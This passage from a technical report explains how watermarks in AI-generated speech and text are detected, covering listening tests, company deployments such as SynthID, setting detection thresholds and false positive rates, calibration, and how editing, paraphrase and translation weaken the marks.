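| VoiceMark | 1.2 dB | 2.14 | 0.910 | 3.32 |
| NeuMark, trained to match the codec copy | 0.8 dB | 2.50 | 0.920 | 4.36 |
| NeuMark, trained to match the original | −0.2 dB | 2.32 | 0.907 | 3.35 |

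AudioSeal's mark has about eleven times the energy of WavMark's, yet its PESQ score is higher, presumably because the speech masks it better. SI-SNR is therefore a poor guide to what people hear. It is even less useful for the codec schemes, because a codec builds a new waveform that needn't match the old one sample by sample. A value near zero means that the change has about as much energy as the speech, but not necessarily that the result sounds bad.

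Testing whether a mark is audible requires human listeners. San Roman and colleagues ran a MUSHRA listening test, in which people rate several versions of the same recording from 0 to 100. AudioSeal averaged 77.1, WavMark 71.5 and the unmarked recordings 80.5. The margins of error were about 6 points for AudioSeal and 7 for WavMark, so the test doesn't show that AudioSeal sounds better than WavMark, or that either sounds worse than unmarked speech.

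The low scores of the codec schemes come partly from the codec. Brulec and colleagues measured a PESQ of 3.89 for speech that had only passed through EnCodec's encoder and decoder, and 3.32 with DeltaMark's shifts added. They emphasise the codec's share of the loss, but the mark's share, a further 0.57, isn't small. In one version of the scheme by Hu and colleagues, the score was 3.73 to two decimal places both with and without the mark. However, their encoder and decoder had been trained together with the mark, so it may have reduced the quality of the speech they rebuild in a way this comparison doesn't show.

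Marking inside the codec makes most sense for a voice generator that already uses a codec to produce its speech, because that speech has already lost whatever quality the codec removes. However, Wu and colleagues have yet to build NeuMark into a complete generator. This method would be a poor way to mark the daughter's videos, which would sound noticeably worse.

Making a mark more robust also tends to make it more audible. When Hu and colleagues gave EnCodec a larger part in training, the share of message bits they recovered after EnCodec compression rose from 79% to 96%, while PESQ fell from 3.73 to 3.51. A further increase raised recovery by only one more point, to 97%, and lowered PESQ to 3.43. Chernin and Fetaya saw PESQ drop more steeply, from 4.02 to 3.06, when they added codecs and other damage to Timbre Watermarking's distortion layer, though further changes brought it back to 4.01.

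### What companies use

SynthID, Google's family of watermarks for different media, has become a shared system for marking speech. Google has marked the output of its music generator Lyria since November 2023, and Gemini 3.5 Live Translate marks the speech it synthesises, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. In May 2026, Google announced that OpenAI, the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs were adopting SynthID; Nvidia had adopted it the year before (Google, 2026).

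According to Google DeepMind's short public description, the audio version of SynthID converts the waveform into a spectrogram, adds the mark and converts the result back. WavMark and Timbre Watermarking follow the same basic steps. ElevenLabs' *Audio Detector* adds that SynthID's mark lies at frequencies masked by the existing sound. Google described its image watermark at length in *SynthID-Image* and its text watermark in a journal article, but it doesn't seem to have published a comparable paper on audio. Outsiders therefore don't know what damage the audio watermark was trained to withstand or how often its detector raises a false alarm.

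Since July 31, 2026, OpenAI has added SynthID to supported audio from ChatGPT and its API, and its public verification tool accepts audio files. Its earlier Voice Engine used a different audio watermark. Coverage depends on the product, the model and how the user exports the file. OpenAI provides signed metadata and a watermark for images but lists only the watermark for audio, so a listener who finds the mark gets no further details about the recording.

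ElevenLabs began by adding SynthID to speech generated by free users and planned to cover all its audio products and subscription levels during July 2026. Nothing it generated before June 2026 carries SynthID, according to its page *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. In the company's announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher claims a high detection rate, few false positives and no added delay before the speech starts, and says that nobody can copy the mark onto audio from elsewhere. The announcement gives no figures to support these claims.

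The ElevenLabs detector looks for the watermark first and uses a classifier if it finds none. The father would need to know which of the two produced a positive result, because the classifier's result is weaker evidence.

Outsiders can test how well a mark survives by using these public tools to generate speech, compressing it or playing it over a telephone line, uploading the result and counting the detections. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, a researcher would have to upload about 300,000 unmarked recordings without getting a false alarm.

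Resemble AI's watermark, PerTh, is easier to examine. The company includes it by default in Chatterbox, its open-source voice generator, and *Chatterbox Turbo* provides a script for reading the mark, so researchers can test as many recordings as they like. The company advertises 99.9% accuracy in *Resemble Watermarker*, but in *Chatterbox Multilingual v3 TTS with embedded watermarking for 25 languages* it claims nearly 100% only for unmodified speech and says that detection gets worse as people alter the recording. Because the code is open, anyone who runs Chatterbox on their own computer can choose not to add the mark.

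## Setting the threshold and working out the error rates

Every detector gives a text or recording a score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. A low threshold catches more marked texts but also flags more unmarked ones, so a developer who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make either error rate look good. The usual method is to choose a tolerable false positive rate first, work out the threshold that produces it, and then measure how many marked texts score higher. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four AI detectors that judge writing style, and they call the tolerated rate a "policy cap". With the cap at 0.5%, only Pangram still detected AI text reliably.

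### From a false positive rate to a threshold

For Gumbel-max sampling, the threshold follows from the Gamma distribution. An unmarked text of 200 tokens scores 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. One unmarked text in 100 scores above 234, and one in 1,000 scores above 247. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 1-in-1,000 threshold at 244, but the Gamma distribution has a longer upper tail, so that threshold would produce nearly twice as many false positives as intended.

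The detection rate depends on the text. The 200-token press release with 50 open choices and 150 forced words has an expected score of 239, only just above the 1% threshold. The table gives approximate detection rates for releases with the same mix:

| Length | Threshold for 1% | Detected | Threshold for 0.1% | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 234 | 62% | 247 | 30% |
| 400 tokens | 448 | 93% | 465 | 74% |
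| 800 tokens | 867 | over 99% | 890 | 99% |

Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten halves the detection rate for the short release but barely changes it for the long one.

Length had a similar effect in OpenAI's tests of textGrain. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower" but gave no percentages in the text of its announcement.

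Detection depends on the model as well as the subject. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, point out that training a raw language model to be a chatbot can leave it with little entropy, which makes its text hard to detect by watermark alone. They improved detection by combining the watermark score with a classifier, but nobody can calculate the combined detector's false positive rate from theory.

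### What a positive result is worth

A false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that a flagged text is 99% likely to carry the mark. That probability also depends on how common marked texts are. Suppose a newsroom tests 10,000 press releases with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| Marked releases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
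|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 99 | 45% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the second a flagged release is more likely to be unmarked than marked.

Odds make the calculation easier. A flag multiplies the odds that a release is marked by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which here is 80. If 1% of releases are marked, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 80 to 99. A negative result multiplies the odds by about 0.2, so if 5% of releases are marked, about 1% of those not flagged are marked.

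A stricter threshold helps most when marked texts are rare. If the newsroom moved to a false positive rate of 0.1% and the detection rate fell to 60%, it would flag 60 of the 100 marked releases and about 10 unmarked ones, so 86% of its flags would be correct. But even a strict threshold can produce many false flags when the volume is high. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) raises this concern. A platform that checked a million unmarked posts a day at a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

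The factor of 80 is an average over all flagged texts. A 200-token release that scores 300 is much stronger evidence than one that scores 235, so a detector is more useful if it reports the p-value. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark.

### Testing many keys or many passages

If a detector runs *m* independent tests, one for each key, and each has a false positive rate of *α*, the chance of at least one false positive is

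1 − (1 − *α*)^*m*

With 64 keys, each tested at a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 47%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated rate by the number of tests. Each key is then tested at a rate of 0.016%, which raises the threshold for a 200-token Gumbel-max text from 234 to 255. The correction works even when the tests overlap, though it is then stricter than necessary.

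The penalty grows if a provider gives every user a different key to trace text to an account. With a million users, the threshold for 200 tokens would be about 290, well above the 239 expected for the marked press release. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that false positives grow out of control when there are many identities or the text is short. It proposes using separate statistics to identify the user and to decide whether the text is marked.

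Testing passages separately causes the same problem. A reporter who checks each of the 20 paragraphs of an unmarked article at a 1% false-positive rate has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. Software can correct for the number of keys and passages it tries, but not for a user who keeps trimming the article and resubmitting it until it is flagged.

### Why real text breaks the p-value

Repetition makes the p-value unreliable for Gumbel-max sampling, as it does for the green list. Suppose the reporter accidentally pastes a 100-token press release into the detector twice. The software counts 200 tokens and applies the threshold of 234, but nearly every number in the second copy repeats one from the first. The score's standard deviation is therefore 20 instead of 14, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 5%.

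Ordinary writing also repeats itself, though less. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, give examples from literature, including Antony's refrain in *Julius Caesar* that Brutus "is an honourable man". *ByteMark* (2026), which presents a watermark based on bytes instead of tokens, reports that a threshold that should have flagged 2.28% of human-written texts flagged 5.1% in Chinese and 4.0% in German when the detector counted every repetition.

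Cai and colleagues prove that, for Gumbel-max sampling, the best possible detection rule counts each combination of window and token only once, so a detector loses no useful evidence by ignoring repeats. Sander and colleagues used a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each to test detectors that ignore repeats. The false positive rate never exceeded the theoretical one, and for the unweighted detectors it matched closely down to about 1 in 10,000. At that rate a million passages should produce about 100 false positives, which is enough for a meaningful check, but at 1 in a million they should produce only one, which is too few.

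Removing repeats within a text doesn't correct for phrases that recur across texts. The theory gives the average false positive rate over all possible keys, but a provider uses only one or a few. If its key happens to give high numbers to very common phrases, many ordinary texts will score slightly too high. Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried many keys on unmarked text and kept one whose p-values matched the theory.

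Quoted passages can cause a more persistent version of the same error. A company may end every press release with the same 150-token description of itself. If that paragraph scores high by chance, it raises the score of every release the company issues, and testing more of them won't reveal the mistake. By contrast, when a human-written article quotes a long answer from Claude, the detector correctly finds marked text, but the reporter would be wrong to conclude that Claude wrote the article. In both cases it is sensible to remove the quotation or standard paragraph and test the rest.

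### Calibrating on unmarked text

Calibration replaces or corrects the theoretical threshold using the scores of texts known to be unmarked. *ChainMark* (2026) describes a simple version for scores measured in standard deviations. It takes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores on unmarked text and, for a target of 1%, sets the threshold at

*μ* + 2.326*σ*

This lowered the measured false positive rate from 2.1% to 1.2% without missing any marked texts. The threshold can also go down. *TANGO* (2026) presents a watermark for language models that fill in words in any order. For one model, ordinary web text had a mean score of −0.46 and a standard deviation of 1.08, so the same formula would put the 1% threshold at 2.05, below the theoretical 2.33.

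The formula still assumes a bell curve. A more direct method is to sort the scores of unmarked texts and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) does this for two watermarks using 4,000 human-written texts, then tests the fixed thresholds on 1,000 others. The false positive rates were 0.90% and 1.20%, or 9 and 12 texts, about as close to 1% as can be expected from a sample of that size. Testing on separate texts is essential because a threshold always looks accurate on the texts used to choose it.

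Setting a threshold for a strict false-positive target requires far more unmarked text. At a target of 0.1%, only four of 4,000 unmarked texts should exceed the threshold, so one or two unusual texts could move it noticeably. *TANGO* reports no false positives in 500 texts, but the 95% confidence interval still allows a rate of up to 0.74%.

The sample also has to resemble the texts the detector will be used on. A threshold set on English news could be wrong for German contracts, which repeat different phrases, and one set on 400-token passages could be wrong for shorter ones.

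### Mixed documents

Marked text often makes up only part of a document. Suppose a 400-token passage has an average Gumbel-max score of 1.3 per token, compared with 1 for unmarked text. Tested alone, the passage scores 120 points more than expected, which is 6 standard deviations. In a 4,000-token report that is otherwise unmarked, the excess is still about 120 points, but the rest of the report adds random variation, so the excess is only 1.9 standard deviations. In a 12,000-token report it is only 1.1, and a test of the whole document would probably miss the watermark.

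TextSeal deals with this dilution by searching for the marked part:

1. The detector divides the document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens, then 100, 200 and so on, moving each window forward by half its length.
2. It ranks the windows by score and calculates p-values for the best candidates.
3. It takes the window with the lowest p-value, sets those tokens aside and searches the rest, up to a maximum of five passages.
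4. It compares the results for the whole document, the best single window and the best combination of windows, and corrects each for the number of possibilities searched. It then multiplies the best p-value by three, because it had three chances to find something.

A 12,000-token report has about 960 windows. If one of them lines up with the marked passage, its p-value is about 1 in 50 million. Multiplying by 960 and then by three gives about 1 in 18,000, which is still strong evidence. In experiments by Sander and colleagues, testing the whole document failed to detect a 400-token marked passage once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, even at a false positive rate of 1%. The search still produced p-values below 1 in 10,000 at 12,000 tokens.

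The search works less well when the marked text is scattered. Sander and colleagues split the 400 marked tokens into equal fragments inside an 8,000-token document, and could detect the watermark with up to three fragments but not with five. A document of that length has about 640 windows, which gives about 880 billion ways to choose five. Five fragments of 80 tokens don't hold enough evidence to remain significant after correcting for that many combinations.

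After a positive result, TextSeal can use a moving average of the token scores to label passages in finer detail. This step no longer corrects for the number of places searched, so the labels indicate where the marked text probably is but have no error rate of their own.

Dilution also happens within a single passage, because forced words add noise but almost no evidence. TextSeal therefore gives each token a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on its entropy, which it estimates with a small language model. Suppose the 50 open choices in the 200-token press release get a weight of 1 and the 150 forced words get a weight of 0.1. The expected excess stays at 39, but the standard deviation falls from 14 to about 7, so the p-value for an average marked release falls from 0.004 to about 2 in a million.

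Entropy estimates aren't that accurate in practice. In tests by Sander and colleagues, weighting by estimates from a compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters lowered the median p-value from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million. Using the original 27-billion-parameter model lowered it to about 1 in 160 million but took 35 times as much memory.

When surviving marked tokens are scattered singly through an edited text, no window isolates them. For textGrain, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that uses the same token scores as OpenAI's detector and works without knowing what fraction survived. They prove that, as texts get longer, the test's rate of missed detections falls faster than that of OpenAI's sum.

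These scores don't measure how much of a document a model wrote. A few open choices in a long text can produce the same total as many weaker ones in a short text. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a China Science Daily report, textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, describes a detection as a lead to follow up that can't establish how much AI wrote and how much people wrote.

### Counting matching bits in speech

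Some speech watermarks carry message bits, and a detector can count how many of them match a known identifier. If each bit read from an unmarked recording were an independent coin toss, the chance of matching at least 14 of 16 would be

(120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 0.21%

There are 120 ways to match exactly 14 bits, 16 ways to match 15 and one way to match all 16. Accepting 13 matches would raise the false positive rate to 1.1%.

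Checking a recording against several identifiers also raises the false positive rate. With 100 identifiers and a threshold of 14 matching bits out of 16, the chance that an unmarked recording matches at least one is about 19%. If a company had assigned all 65,536 possible messages, every recording would match one perfectly, because a decoder of this kind always returns some message. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* deals with the same problem in text by testing for the presence of a mark before reading the message.

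Bits read from real speech are unlikely to behave like independent coin tosses. A trained network calculates all of them from the same sound, so a steady hum or a particular voice could push several bits in the same direction. Suppose the 16 bits form eight pairs and, on unmarked speech, both bits in a pair always have the same value. If the identifier also has equal bits in every pair, each pair matches completely or not at all. Matching 14 bits then requires only seven of the eight pairs to match, and the false positive rate is 3.5%, about 17 times the calculated rate. If the identifier has unequal bits in every pair, exactly eight bits always match and there are no false positives. The 0.21% rate is correct on average over all possible identifiers, but it may be wrong for a voice generator that uses only one.

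Longer recordings don't necessarily solve this. When a watermark repeats its message every second, ten seconds of speech give ten readings, but the voice, microphone and background noise stay the same. If they distort one reading, they may distort all ten in the same way.

A speech detector therefore needs calibration on unmarked recordings, as does a network such as AudioSeal's, whose score has no known distribution. As with text, this means scoring a large collection, setting the threshold so that only the tolerated share scores above it, and checking it on recordings kept aside. A detector meant for the father's phone call should be calibrated on telephone speech, with its background noise, silences and compression. The check should also use new speakers, because a thousand clips of ten people are weak evidence of how often the detector will be wrong about an eleventh.

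### What a published figure has to state

OpenAI's figure for textGrain is about 80% of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1%. Meta's test of its own version of textGrain gave 89% at the same length and a rate of 0.1%, a much stricter condition. The two results don't contradict each other. Meta had a different model answer general questions, while OpenAI's passages were on psychology, and the two companies may have used different settings. A detection rate means little unless the publication also states:

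- the false positive rate, whether it comes from theory or measurement, and how many unmarked items of what kind the testers used to check it
- the length of the marked items, in tokens or seconds
- the model, its temperature, the subject and the language
- the number of marked items and the margin of error, which was 4 percentage points for Meta's textGrain result
- any editing, compression or re-recording between generation and detection
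- the number of keys, identifiers and passages tried, and the correction for them
- whether the detector had help from a language model or access to the prompt

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector because it depends on the share of marked items in the test. If 1% of recordings carry a mark, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

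## Testing whether a text watermark survives editing, paraphrase and translation

Most of the detection rates so far are for unaltered text. Editing lowers them, often by far more than the share of words changed, because the evidence from each token usually depends on its neighbours too.

### How edits weaken the signal

To score a token, the detector needs that token and its seed window, the *h* tokens before it. If an editor changes any of these *h* + 1 tokens, the detector computes an unrelated colour or keyed number, and the position gives no more evidence than unmarked text. Suppose the editor changes a share *e* of the tokens at random. Each token survives with probability 1 − *e*, so the share of the signal that survives is about

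(1 − *e*)^(*h* + 1)

The expected *z* shrinks in the same proportion. The 200-token press release with 130 green tokens starts at *z* = 4.24:

| Tokens changed | Seed window | Signal left | Expected *z* | p-value at that *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 token | 81% | 3.43 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 4 tokens | 59% | 2.50 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 1 token | 56% | 2.39 | 0.009 |
| 25% | 4 tokens | 24% | 1.01 | 0.16 |

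Changing 10% of the tokens weakens the watermark about as much with a four-token window as changing 25% does with a one-token window. At a threshold of 2.33, which gives a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would nearly always flag the first release, flag the next two a little more than half the time, and usually miss the last.

Making up for the loss takes a much longer text, because *z* grows only with the square root of the length. A text that has lost 76% of its signal needs about 3,550 tokens to get back to a *z* of 4.24, nearly 18 times the length of the press release.

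The formula assumes that the changes are scattered. If the press officer rewrites one 50-token paragraph and leaves the rest alone, a detector with a four-token window loses only those 50 tokens and the next four, so 73% of the signal survives instead of 24%. Insertions and deletions also damage the signal because each one changes every window that spans it, as Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VOW*, a paper on a green-list watermark for private audits.

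### Copying, trimming and changing words

Copying and pasting changes no tokens, so it doesn't weaken the watermark. Trimming leaves the signal in the remaining text almost intact, though a shorter text gives weaker evidence. Moving whole sentences affects the signal only in the first few tokens of each. With 25-token sentences and a four-token window, moving them would destroy about 16% of the signal.

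Replacing words with synonyms weakens detection more. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) tested 400-token texts generated by OPT-1.3B and watermarked with Gumbel-max sampling. At a false positive rate of 1%, the usual detector identified 87.8% of the unedited texts, but only 64.7% after random synonyms had replaced 5% of the tokens. It identified 30.2% when the changes were made to the 5% of tokens with the strongest signal, which can't be located without the key. Despite the paper's title, no people edited these texts. Human editors also cut phrases and rework whole sentences, so random replacement only roughly approximates their edits.

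In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, changing 25% of the words cut the detection rate to 17%, again at a target false positive rate of 1%, according to Rijo. iMagazine's *OpenAI znakuje tekst w ChatGPT pod unijny bat* (2026) specifies that the words were replaced with synonyms. The detection rate for unedited passages was 80% or 95%, so if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, between a third and a half of the signal survived. The formula gives about the same result for a seed window of two or three tokens.

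Luan and colleagues reported much higher detection rates in a test that sounds harsher. They replaced 30% of the eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, in answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, VOW and two versions of the original green-list scheme each detected more than 85% of the edited texts once the texts were long enough. A distortion-free scheme designed for robustness detected less than 70% at every length.

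One reason for the difference is that 30% of eligible words is less than 30% of all words. Another is that VOW starts with a very strong mark. It detects 99.4% of unedited 200-token texts even at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, so the mark can lose much of its signal and still be detected at a false positive rate of 1%. The mark is strong because it distorts the text, which raised perplexity from 5.10 to 6.71. A claim that a watermark survives changes to some percentage of the words therefore means little without the length of the text and the strength of the mark before editing.

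### Paraphrase

A paraphrase can change most of the words and their order. In their 2023 follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the green-list watermark could survive this in long texts. After people thoroughly reworded marked text, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens to find the mark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. They explained that paraphrases tend to keep short runs of the original wording, and a run longer than the seed window still carries evidence of the mark.

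That finding suggests that a watermark in a short press release would be hard to detect. A p-value of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a *z* of about 4.26. A text a quarter as long, with the same share of its signal intact, would have an average *z* of half that, or 2.13, which is too low to be flagged even at a false positive rate of 1%.

Many later test results look worse partly because the texts are short. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, generated 200-token texts with Llama-3.2-3B and had an OpenAI model from 2024 reword them. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 19.9% for the green list and to 42.3% for SynthID-Text.

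Paraphrasing software has also improved. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, compared four kinds of rewording on 500 news-like texts from each of three small models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the green-list watermark in 99.6% of unedited texts from Qwen3-1.7B. Detection fell to 80.4% when an older program reworded each sentence separately, 45.4% when another reworded whole passages, and 10.6% when a current language model with 27 billion parameters rewrote the entire text. The same full rewrite reduced detection to 7.4% for Gumbel-max sampling and 11.2% for SynthID-Text.

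Better paraphrasers don't account for the whole decline. Luan and colleagues repeated an earlier test with a model of the GPT-3.5 generation but generated their texts under different settings, and the detectors separated marked from unmarked text less well than the earlier work had reported. When they switched to a model of the GPT-5.6 generation, VOW detected fewer than 10% of the texts after either paraphrase, whichever seed window it used, and no scheme in the test remained reliably detectable.

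The choice of measure can hide such failures. Many papers report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. In tests by Gumma and colleagues, a scheme called k-SwordStamp had an AUC of 96.9% on rewritten text, but at a false positive rate of 1% it detected only 56.0% of the same texts. AUC can be high even when detection is this low because it also counts performance at false positive rates too high to accept.

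A mark trained into the model itself is also vulnerable to paraphrasing. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes WoE, a scheme for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. WoE trains a few secretly chosen experts to favour green words, so that anyone who steals the model gets the mark with it. The owner detects the mark by running a suspect text through the original model to see where those experts would have been active. At a false positive rate of 1%, paraphrasing reduced the detection rate from 95.3% to 34.9% for the model OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Paraphrasing weakens detection because it replaces the green words and also changes which experts the text activates.

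### Translation

Translation changes nearly every token, so by the formula almost no signal should remain, except in names, figures and the occasional shared word. When Schäfer and colleagues had their 200-token English texts translated into German, the detector found 2.7% of those marked with the green list and 2.3% of those marked with SynthID-Text. For French, the rates were 1.9% and 2.5%. All four rates are close to the 1% that the detector should flag by chance. Rijo reports that textGrain's signal also mostly disappears in translation.

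In the same test, the detector for UnbiasedWM, another scheme that depends on exact tokens, flagged 17.0% of the German translations as watermarked. That rate is suspiciously high, since the scheme has no obvious means of surviving translation. Schäfer and colleagues set every threshold on unmarked English text and warn that the real false positive rate may be different in German. The detector may simply give German text higher scores, whether or not it is marked.

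### Shorter windows and detectors built for edited text

The easiest way to help a watermark survive editing is to shorten the seed window. If an editor changes 25% of the tokens, 24% of the signal survives with a four-token window, 56% with a one-token window and 75% with no window, as in Unigram. In the paraphrase tests by Luan and colleagues, VOW kept the most signal with a one-token window and almost none with a four-token window, but even the one-token version failed the test. A shorter window also makes the green lists easier for an outsider to learn.

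Other repairs change only the detector. The usual detector for Gumbel-max sampling adds up all the scores, so noise from edited tokens can hide the signal from the few that survive. Li and colleagues' detector, Tr-GoF, compares the distribution of the keyed numbers with the one expected in unmarked text, where 1% should be above 0.99, 5% above 0.95, and so on. It makes this comparison at many cut-offs and uses the largest discrepancy, ignoring the most extreme scores because they make the result unstable.

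Suppose a 400-token text has been edited so heavily that only eight tokens still carry the mark, each with a keyed number above 0.99. They raise the expected sum from 400 to about 437, which is below the 1% threshold of 448. But about 12 tokens now have numbers above 0.99, compared with four in unmarked text. Only about one in 1,100 unmarked texts would have 12 or more above that single cut-off. Tr-GoF needs a stricter threshold because it tests many cut-offs, but it would still have a good chance of detecting this mark.

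Li and colleagues prove that Tr-GoF keeps its advantage over sums as texts get longer. As in the proof about textGrain, a larger *p* means fewer surviving marked tokens and a larger *q* means more predictable text. Sums can work reliably only if *p* + *q* is below 1/2. Tr-GoF works whenever 2*p* + *q* is below 1, and no test can work beyond that limit. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the chance of a word other than the most likely one is 16%, a sum needs roughly 6% of the tokens to survive and Tr-GoF needs roughly 2.5%. In experiments, Tr-GoF gained more when the edits hit the strongest tokens than when they were random. Li and colleagues describe its overall performance as competitive and sometimes superior.

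Deletions cause a further problem for schemes that hide a message, because every later bit moves to a new position. If the message begins 10110 and the editor deletes the first token, the detector recovers 0110, which differs from the original at three of the first four positions. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) instead has the detector count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the recovered bits into each possible message, and choose the closest. This helps with deletions and light paraphrasing but not with insertions or heavier rewriting. The detector must also search a list of up to 16.8 million messages, and the scheme strongly biases the model's word choices.

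### Marks on meaning

Paraphrasing changes a text's words but keeps its meaning, so a designer can try attaching the watermark to the meaning. Such schemes use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence as a point in space. Texts with similar meanings lie close together.

An early scheme, SIR, uses the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens to decide which words to favour. It would favour roughly the same words after "today was cold and" as after "it was chilly today and". But it may favour "overcast" and not "grey", so replacing "overcast" with "grey" can still remove evidence of the watermark. A successor, X-SIR, groups words with similar meanings and treats all the words in a group the same way.

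Schäfer and colleagues' scheme, DEW, makes the treatment vary gradually with meaning. It uses the key to scramble the embeddings of the preceding text and of each candidate word, then measures how closely the two scrambled lists of numbers align. If *c* is that alignment, from −1 to 1, and *n* is the number of numbers in each list, the software adds

*λ* tanh(*γ*√*n* *c*)

to the word's score. Here *λ* sets the strength, *γ* sets how quickly the push levels off, and tanh keeps it between −*λ* and *λ*. With *λ* = 2.5, *γ* = 0.5 and √*n* *c* = 1, the push is about 1.16, which multiplies the word's weight by 3.2. A close synonym gets a similar push, and so may its German translation.

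k-SemStamp works on whole sentences. The key divides the space of meanings into allowed and forbidden regions, and the model writes sentences until one falls in an allowed region. The table gives detection rates from Schäfer and colleagues for 200-token texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, and the time to generate each text, which was 3.8 seconds without a mark:

| Scheme | Unedited | Paraphrased | German | French | Seconds |
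|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 3.8 |
| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% | 7.2 |
| X-SIR | 91.9% | 58.6% | 29.3% | 21.3% | 6.0 |
| DEW | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% | 4.8 |
| k-SemStamp | 81.9% | 24.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 56.8 |

DEW has the best results for translation, though these also depend on thresholds set on English text. SIR survives paraphrasing well but lowers the quality of the text. A language model that compared marked and unmarked texts picked the unmarked ones more often, by 26 percentage points for SIR and 11 for DEW.

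SemField, by Gumma and colleagues, also marks whole sentences but has no forbidden regions. It works as follows:

1. The key determines a random direction *ω* in the space of meanings.
2. The language model writes 64 candidates for the next sentence.
3. For each candidate, the software adds the sentence's embedding to the sum of those already chosen, and keeps the candidate that brings the total closest to *ω*.

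To check a text, the detector adds up the embeddings of its sentences to get a total *A*, and computes

*Z* = *ω* · *A* / |*A*|

where the numerator measures how far *A* extends in the secret direction and |*A*| is its length. Reordering the sentences doesn't change the sum, and neither does repeating the whole text change *Z*. Averaged over keys, *Z* for unmarked text follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

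When the 27-billion-parameter model rewrote texts from OPT-1.3B, their average *Z* fell by about 30%, from 4.42 to 3.09. On Qwen3-1.7B, SemField detected 71.4% of the rewritten texts at a false positive rate of 1%. A variant that uses the first sentence to choose between *ω* and its opposite detected 76.0%, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier scheme. After random deletion of 80% of the sentences, SemField still detected between 71.8% and 80.6% of the texts, depending on the model.

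SemField has to generate 64 sentences for every one the reader sees. A provider could generate them in parallel but would still have to pay for the computation, and a streaming chatbot would have to finish each sentence before showing its first word. A bell curve also puts the threshold for a 1% false positive rate at 2.33, but the unmarked texts in the experiment required about 2.56, so the theoretical threshold would flag more than 1% of them.

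A watermark embedded in a text's meaning can also carry over into human writing. If a reporter rewords a watermarked press release sentence by sentence, the result is like the paraphrases used in the tests, so the detector may flag it even though the reporter chose every word.

### What a fair test includes

A robustness test needs a paraphraser at least as capable as the ones people use now, and the paraphraser should work on whole texts. Programs that reword one sentence at a time preserve the sentence boundaries that many meaning-based schemes rely on, so *AliMark* (2026), a paper on marking sentences, tests sentence-level and whole-text paraphrasers separately. Paraphrasing the text only once may also be too weak a test. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) evaluates detection of green-list watermarks after one to eight successive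 paraphrases, using texts of 300 to 1,500 tokens.

The test must then check that the meaning survived. A rewrite that turns the text into nonsense could remove any watermark, and one that barely changes the wording proves little about robustness. In *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026), paraphrases of watermarked translations were often poor, so a low detection rate on them would not have been fair evidence against the watermark. te Lintelo and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in two texts, scaled so that unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1. Their paraphrases scored 0.63 against the originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored only 0.13. An average like this can miss a deleted "not", so someone should also read a sample. Comparing lengths helps too,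 because shortening a text removes evidence of the watermark in addition to what the rewording removes.

Testers should also paraphrase unmarked text and run it through the same detector. Te Lintelo and colleagues did this and found a false positive rate of at most 1.1%, so false positives can't explain their detection rates of 34.9% and 57.0%. Schäfer and colleagues reworded and translated only marked texts, so the actual false positive rate for their paraphrases and translations is unknown. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested a scheme that hides a signature in a model's internal activity. Its detector separated marked text from human text slightly less well when the human text had also been paraphrased.

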